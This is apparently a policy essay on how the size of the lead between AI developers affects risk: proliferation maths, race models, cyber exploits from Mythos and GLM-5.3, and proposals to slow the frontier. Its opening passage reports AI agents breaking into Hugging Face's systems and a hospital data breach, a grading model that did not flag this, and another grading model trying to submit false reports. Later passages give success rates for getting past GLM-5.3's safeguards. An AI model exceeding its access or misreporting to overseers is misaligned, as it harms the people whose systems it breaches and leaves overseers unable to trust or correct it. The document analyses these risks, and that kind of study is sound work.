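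The leader also has the most expertise and the strongest tools. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched billions of past runs for similar behaviour and found the Medicare breach. It also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but describe a related argument for it. Better models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study and more capable assistants, so progress at the frontier may make control possible.

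These tools help only if they work and the leader uses them. OpenAI had not applied its main monitoring system to the tests that went wrong in July. In the hospital data case, the AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In October, another grading model tried to submit false reports about its findings. If a company supervises its strongest models with other models from the same family, the supervisors may share some of the same faults.

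One careful developer might also be easier to supervise than many. A government could concentrate its inspectors on a few data centres and a few hundred key staff, and a single decision could stop the most dangerous training runs. With twenty developers at the same level, all twenty would have to be careful. This is probably the best argument that a wide gap can make control easier, but it assumes that the leading developer is careful. To check this, inspectors would need access to its internal models and the ability to understand them, and a wide gap makes the models harder to understand.

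## What happens to risk when many actors hold the same capability

When a dangerous capability spreads, more actors can use it to check and defend against one another, but more can also do harm with it, on purpose or by accident. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether one actor can stop another's attack or mistake in time, and that differs greatly between software and biology.

### Counting the holders

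Suppose each of n holders has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% a year, the annual risk is about 3% with three holders and about 26% with thirty. With a single holder, the cumulative risk would take thirty years to reach 26%. The 1% is illustrative. Nobody knows the true figure for any capability, and it may rise if the holders race one another.

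Independence is a strong assumption, because many followers train on the outputs of the same few leading models and their own models may share faults. If half of each holder's risk came from a fault that all the models shared, thirty holders would give a yearly risk of about 14%. If all of it did, the yearly risk would be 1%, the same as for one holder. Shared faults lower the chance of a failure in any given year, but the expected number of failures stays the same because they are bunched into fewer years. When the shared fault appears, every holder fails at once and nobody is left to help.

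Mutual defence can make the total risk fall as the number of holders grows. Suppose each of n holders has a yearly probability p of a failure, which becomes a catastrophe only if no other holder stops it. If each of the others independently has a 10% chance of stopping it, each holder's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe falls to p · 0.9^(n − 1). With p at 1%, the total still rises with the first few holders, but it peaks at just under 4% with nine or ten and then declines.

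| Holders | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared fault | Each other holder has a 10% chance of stopping a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 26% | 14% | 1.4% |

The last column depends heavily on that 10%. If each of the others had only a 1% chance of stopping a failure, thirty holders would give a risk of 20%. Thirty defenders with similar tools would also tend to miss the same attacks, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of adding defenders.

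In a small case of mutual defence in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

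### The worst, the average and the best system

Fogelson and colleagues raise a similar question about alignment, meaning how reliably an AI system does what people intend. If many developers have models close to the frontier, the outcome may depend on the worst-aligned system, the average one or the best. If a single misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, the worst one matters most and the spread of capabilities is alarming. If many aligned systems can defend against a few bad ones, the average matters most and the spread may be protective. Fogelson and colleagues do not choose between these possibilities.

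Adding developers can make the worst system much worse even if no developer becomes less careful. For example, suppose each system's alignment score is a random draw between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. With three developers, the worst system scores 25 on average and the best 75. With thirty, the worst scores about 3 and the best about 97, while the average across all systems stays at 50.

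A single holder of a capability can account for most of the total risk. If twenty-nine holders each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and the thirtieth has a 10% chance, the total yearly risk is about 13%. Without the thirtieth holder, it would be about 3%. Persuading the other twenty-nine to be more careful would therefore reduce the total only slightly, to 10% at best.

### Fixed danger thresholds

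Some harms require only a certain level of ability. Fogelson and colleagues cite automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do either task reliably, further improvement may add little danger. Followers will eventually reach the same level, even if the leader is far ahead by then.

If a fixed budget buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the number of years before a follower can afford a capability is

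t = ln(original cost / follower's budget) / ln 3.92

A capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $1 million about five years later. This estimate does not depend on the leader's current position. Followers who distil the leader's model or download somebody else's weights can acquire the capability much sooner.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

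The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Export controls can limit who builds a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls are somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, but that they have still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

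Some dangers have no fixed threshold. As capability increases, attackers may keep getting better at hitting many targets, moving quickly and getting round active defenders. In these respects, an attacker with last year's model could still be at a disadvantage against a defender with this year's.

### Software and biology

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Fogelson and colleagues point out that attack and defence may depend on different skills. One model might be slightly better at finding flaws in software and another at repairing them or detecting intruders. Knowing that a skill will spread is therefore not enough to tell whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

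Attackers have long had an advantage in software because they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thinks AI could change this. *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) quotes its view that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Mozilla says that until now the industry considered it unrealistic to eliminate exploits and tried to make them expensive instead. But a developer can run the same AI as the attackers before releasing a program, and can copy each repair to millions of computers at almost no cost.

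This works only if people install the repairs quickly. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't yet installed it is still vulnerable. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) for 8 of them. The model also built 8 exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, and each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a similar test with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. The model exploited flaws in six releases of Firefox, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

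Biological defence is slower because, even after someone finds a weakness in the human immune system, somebody has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, suggests preparing with broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Giving the public a stronger AI model does not complete these projects, which are large and need physical supply chains.

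Biological attackers also have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, whereas a hacker may need only a computer. Companies that synthesise DNA can therefore screen orders. But AI providers may no longer be able to spot dangerous requests if attackers run models on their own hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* observes that this leaves no outside company to detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

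In biology, the risk from thirty holders is probably closer to the table's column for independent failures, because other holders can do little once a disease is spreading. For well-maintained software, the risk is closer to the column for mutual defence. Hospitals and factories with old equipment that nobody updates fall in between, even though they too are attacked through software.

### Time to prepare

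If followers will eventually get a dangerous capability, the lag between leader and follower gives people time to prepare. Toner calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

Bernardi and colleagues describe kinds of defence that could be put in place during this time. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given capability after it has spread, from limits on which AI capabilities exist and who gets them. Adaptation can make harmful use harder or more costly, make attempts less likely to succeed, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include better intrusion detection, information-sharing networks, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair.

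Let D be the time that defences need, B the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and F any warning before it first appears. If defenders start work as soon as they are warned, the period in which attackers have the capability and the defences are not ready is

D − (B + F)

or zero if that is negative. If defences take two years and a capability spreads five months after appearing without warning, attackers have a period of 19 months. Delaying the spread by three months reduces this to 16. Secrecy can waste the buffer, because if a developer keeps a new capability to itself and tells nobody, outside defenders cannot start.

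Toner supports modest delays in release and better forecasts, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

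### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic deliberately tried to use such a buffer. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected the ability to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use it safely. It therefore gave the model only to the defenders in Project Glasswing, namely the project's launch partners and over 40 other organisations.

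*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. If this is right, restricting access to Mythos mainly kept attackers from using it to build exploits, and defenders could have found many of the same flaws with public models.

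Mozilla's experience suggests a larger gain. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Some of the increase may reflect greater effort.

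### What the defenders found and fixed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. That flaw now has a patch, but most of the others were still waiting for one in May:

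| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check, because maintainers had asked it to.)

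About 62% of the checked flaws were real and as severe as the model had estimated. If the same is true of the rest, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source code, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or about 2%. That count is probably too low, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and it was taken early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up. A severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

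Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects were therefore mainly short of people to check reports and write repairs, work often done by volunteers. Access to a stronger model did little to relieve that shortage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repairs to users.

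### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic itself shortened the period of exclusive access in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. However, Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic kept control of the weights. The date when a comparable model became available without effective safeguards is more important for attackers.

In late July that still seemed some way off. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 was much closer to them on general ability.

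Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws and would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5, but it did worse than Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using their strongest models for this work.

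Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's assessment also found that GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking.

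GLM-5.3 still had clear limits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested it. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind the leading closed models.

Evidence that an open-weight model has caught up grew stronger in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model did about as well as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released the Kimi weights in November, so the gap was again about five months. The best closed models have improved since June, and AISI thinks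 the gap has broadly held.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it. AISI's result suggests that this did not make the model weak at complete attacks, which also require skills such as planning and moving through a network.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more of the later stage of training. Moonshot therefore went from K3's poor results in July to the level of Mythos 5 without building a new base model. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the July and December tests were different. Still, the case is close to what Toner feared, since K3's weights were already public and anyone with enough compute and skill could have tried to train it further.

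### Whether the spread has caused much harm

In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. By October, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break.

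A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October", came next, followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the original argument but is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. Lambert adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

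A rise in newly disclosed flaws is hard to interpret, because it would also happen if defenders were finding more of them. Thefts and outages are better evidence of harm, but cryptocurrency companies were losing large sums to hackers long before these models existed. By the end of October the spread of Mythos-level hacking had not caused the disaster that some people predicted in April. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the months of early patching, so how much the patching helped is unknown.

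## How the size of a lead changes the incentive to be careful

When more developers come close to the frontier, the leader has less time to spare. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend four months on extra safety tests and still release first, but a company one week ahead would lose its place by doing the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this pressure on individual products, where a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If this argument is right, narrowing a capability gap makes the developers at the front less careful.

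### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

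A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s₁, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s₁ − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s₁ − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s₁, which is worth s₁(1 − e) to the second team. Cutting corners therefore pays if

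s₁ − Δ > s₁(1 − e), or s₁ > Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake it. Going higher could lose it the race, and staying lower would add risk for no benefit. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, which is also its chance of a good outcome.

At full hostility (e = 1), a lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 gives 80%. Halving the hostility lowers these chances to 20% and 60%, so it reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead does.

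Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the typical lead. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so the average lead is μ/(n + 1) with n teams. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. These are the chances of disaster at μ = 2, from the paper's formulas:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
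|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance is safest, because a team that can't tell whether a rival is close has less reason to take risks. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Adding teams can then lower the chance of disaster. At μ = 4 and hostility 0.5, it falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

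### Whether leaders spend their leads on safety

In this model, winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions. A real company can also use a lead to make money or to get further ahead.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the hurry comes from rivalry by modelling three companies in a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 4.1% chance if a common rule sets their pace to maximise their joint payoff. Each company races partly to win the commercial prize and partly because it bears only some of the losses from a catastrophe. Removing only the contest for the prize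 closes over 90% of the difference in risk.

That suggests a company with no rival in reach would slow down most of the way by itself. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Removing the contest also closes less of the difference, 69%, if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, and even less if the calculation removes the two causes in the other order.

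*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a race in which a long lead can make the leader less careful. Each of two firms earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. The safe level of capability rises steadily whatever the firms do, and if either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The leader can slow to the safe pace, let the follower catch up and hope that both then stay at that pace.

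In one of the paper's numerical examples, racing forever is worth 0.345 to a leader that starts exactly at the safe level. If its lead is G and the follower will slow down after catching up, slowing down is worth

0.333 · (1 − q) + 0.4 · q, where q = e^(−6G)

The safe pace is worth 0.4 to the leader once the firms are level, but only 0.333 while the follower is still catching up. With a lead of 0.1, slowing down is worth 0.370, which beats racing. With a lead of 0.4, it is worth 0.339, which is not enough to beat racing, because the leader has to wait too long for the follower to catch up.

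This applies to intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is high enough, the leader slows down however far ahead it is, and if it is low enough, neither firm slows down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, concludes that the fear of coming second can keep players racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

The models differ mainly in how they define a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a race with a finish, and a lead is spare time before it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, and it treats a lead as a source of income that the leader loses by waiting. The first model fits a race to superintelligence better, and the second fits the AI market of 2026.

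### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI's record is the closest we have to a test of whether a comfortable lead makes a developer more careful. In 2023, when its GPT-4 was the strongest public model, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it never kept the promise.

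By 2026 the leading companies were close together. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and critics cited that decision in a public statement in November, The Next Web reported. In September six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

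The race model would predict all of this for small leads. However, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, while rivals were close behind, so close competition evidently leaves some room for caution. Nobody was far ahead in 2026, so these decisions are not good evidence of what a company with a two-year lead would do.

Governments can try to protect a lead rather than use it to be more careful. Abiri quotes US Vice President Vance, who warned in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The United States was ahead of China at the time, although its lead was near its smallest.

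### A safe AI in the wrong hands

*Racing to the Precipice* counts the outcome as a success whenever the winner's AI does what the winner wants. If the winner uses it to dominate everyone else, the paper includes that harm only as hostility in the other teams' calculations. A wide lead makes such abuse easier, which may offset some of the safety the lead provides.

In the example at full hostility, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of a working AI from 20% to 40%. If a leader with the smaller lead would never abuse its AI, one with the larger lead would have to do so half the time to cancel the gain. Increasing the lead from 0.8 to 1 raises the chance of a working AI from 80% to 100%, and a 20% chance of abuse is enough to cancel that gain. Extra lead therefore becomes less worthwhile as the technology gets safer and accidents become less likely.

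### Leads that nobody can see

A leader can match its safety level to its lead only if it knows how large the lead is. Suppose, again at full hostility, that it is 0.4 ahead but thinks it is 0.2 ahead. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80% instead of 60%. If it is instead 0.2 ahead but thinks it is 0.4 ahead, it chooses 0.4, and a better-informed rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.2. The chance of disaster is again about 80%.

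Companies in 2026 could see one another's public models but not their internal ones, so both mistakes were possible. More openness about internal progress would help prevent them, but close rivals would also learn that they are close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close.

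Fudenberg and Koh make a stronger case for visibility. In a version of their model where internal capabilities become visible only after a fixed delay, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough.

A second paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds trust between firms. Each firm wants to stop if the other does, but suspects the other may be one that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, detecting faster whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Very fast detection solves this problem.

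### Followers take risks too

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter, but in practice a follower can also deploy an unsafe system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so narrowing the gap increases the danger. If the states are very hostile and the follower is close behind, the follower compromises on safety to compensate for its disadvantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

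Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such choices on 338 people, who played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

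The experiment did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players took about as many risks at a maximum of 60% as at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and much more likely right after their opponent did.

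The effect of position was barely significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in a slightly simpler one (p = 0.113). It also appeared only among players who had chosen safe development in the previous round. Being ahead did not make the others more careful. The response to the opponent's choice was much more robust, which suggests that a follower may pay more attention to whether the leader is being careful than to the size of its lead. Since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

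### Openness and the length of a lead

Bostrom has used the same reasoning to warn about openness in AI development. If developers share source code and scientific results, followers catch up and the leader's margin shrinks. The race could become so close when advanced AI arrives that nobody can win while using a safety method that slows development or reduces performance. Bostrom thinks some kinds of openness may well help, such as sharing safety methods or being open about a project's goals.

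Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about complete openness. If every company published its findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI, so the company would bear the full risk its research adds. In Gan's model, the companies then slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule.

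The disagreement is about what happens when the gap reaches zero. In *Racing to the Precipice*, level teams can still win by dropping their precautions, so a tie is the most dangerous position. In Gan's ideal case, level teams can't win at all. In practice, openness is much closer to the situation Bostrom worries about, because companies publish late and keep their best work private. Gan acknowledges this and adds that published findings reach foreign rivals. Partial openness shortens the lead but still leaves teams something to win by racing.

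### Sabotage and deterrence

A state that is falling behind can slow the leader down instead of speeding up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the follower must act before the leader's project succeeds, because its survival is at stake whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI. A loss of control would endanger everyone, while a leader that kept control could do what it liked to the follower.

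*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state makes a bid for dominance, because each expects its rivals to disable its project first. The rivals could begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt training data or model weights. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Burying a large data centre could protect it from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could still use hackers and insiders.

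Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position but have to keep it stable. They suggest measures such as making clear in advance which action would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time.

Their historical examples of preventive action give the theory less support. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and in the early 1960s the US government considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, is a better precedent, but its target was a much weaker state.

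Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than delay AI. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a developer train dangerous models without a huge data centre that rivals could attack. If companies improved their cyber defences, missiles would be the only remaining means of sabotage, and a state might fire them at the wrong building because it misjudged what was inside. The threat of sabotage also works only if both sides already believe in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence completely, since an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

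*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects expert papers that differ on what would provoke an attack. Karl Mueller argues that beliefs matter more than facts, so a state might strike because it wrongly expects its rival to become invincible. Mueller also notes that a victim may not know who sabotaged it, which makes threats of retaliation less effective. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone has got, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem because it makes developers less careful.

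The fear of domination weakens the claim that longer leads increase safety. *Racing to the Precipice* keeps hostility fixed, but followers may become more hostile as the leader pulls away. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and hostility doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. A leader that expects sabotage also has a reason to finish quickly and hide its work, which leaves less time for precautions and makes outside checks harder.

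### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to human-level AI is against a state's own interest, even if it would probably win. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and change two of them:

| Outcome | Your payoff, according to supporters of racing | Your payoff, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only you race | 4 | 3 |
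| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. The revision lowers the value of racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. It lowers the value of a mutual race because of accidents, misuse and war. A race leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. It also makes tests for dangerous abilities much less useful, because any developer that stopped when its model failed would fall behind.

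Even with the revised numbers, if the rival's decision is fixed, racing is as good as holding back against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the decision isn't fixed, because racing convinces the rival that it has to race too. Suppose racing makes the rival certain to race. Racing then has a payoff of 1, and restraint is better if it makes the chance that the rival holds back greater than one in three. The paper warns against relying on anything but the order of the payoffs, so the one-in-three figure is only an illustration. They also leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, since human extinction could be much worse than losing.

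Their case therefore depends on how much one side's restraint influences the other. In July 2025 they thought there was still no real race to human-level AI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Strong open-weight models were still appearing in late 2026, but by then the US government had debated banning them and accused Chinese companies of building their models on American ones.

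## Ways to narrow a gap and what each does to the risk

People who want to narrow a capability gap may mean slowing the leader, raising the followers' capabilities, or letting outsiders see what the leader has without giving it to anyone else.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 170 on Epoch's index and the follower's scores 162. If the leader stops at 170 while the follower climbs to 168, the gap shrinks and the strongest model in the world is no stronger than before. If the leader publishes its weights, the gap disappears, but everyone now has a model that scores 170. If the leader lets inspectors in, the capability gap is still 8 points, but a gap in knowledge narrows because someone outside the company now knows about the lead.

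| | Misuse by the leader | Loss of control | Misuse by others | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the leader | Falls, because its advantage is smaller | Falls, if developers spend the time on safety | New dangers arrive later, but existing ones keep spreading | Falls if everyone slows down, rises if only the leader does |
| Raising the followers | Falls, because others can resist or expose it | Unclear: more people look for faults, but more developers can fail | Rises | Rises if followers can build the next model, changes little if they can only use this one |
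| Giving outsiders sight | Falls, if they can act on what they see | Falls somewhat, because problems come to light sooner | Changes little unless secrets leak | Unclear: mutual restraint is easier to check, but close rivals learn that they are close |

These effects follow from the mechanisms in the earlier sections, but nobody has measured them. Most real proposals combine more than one kind of narrowing.

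### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up with AI's capabilities. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

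Under the speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

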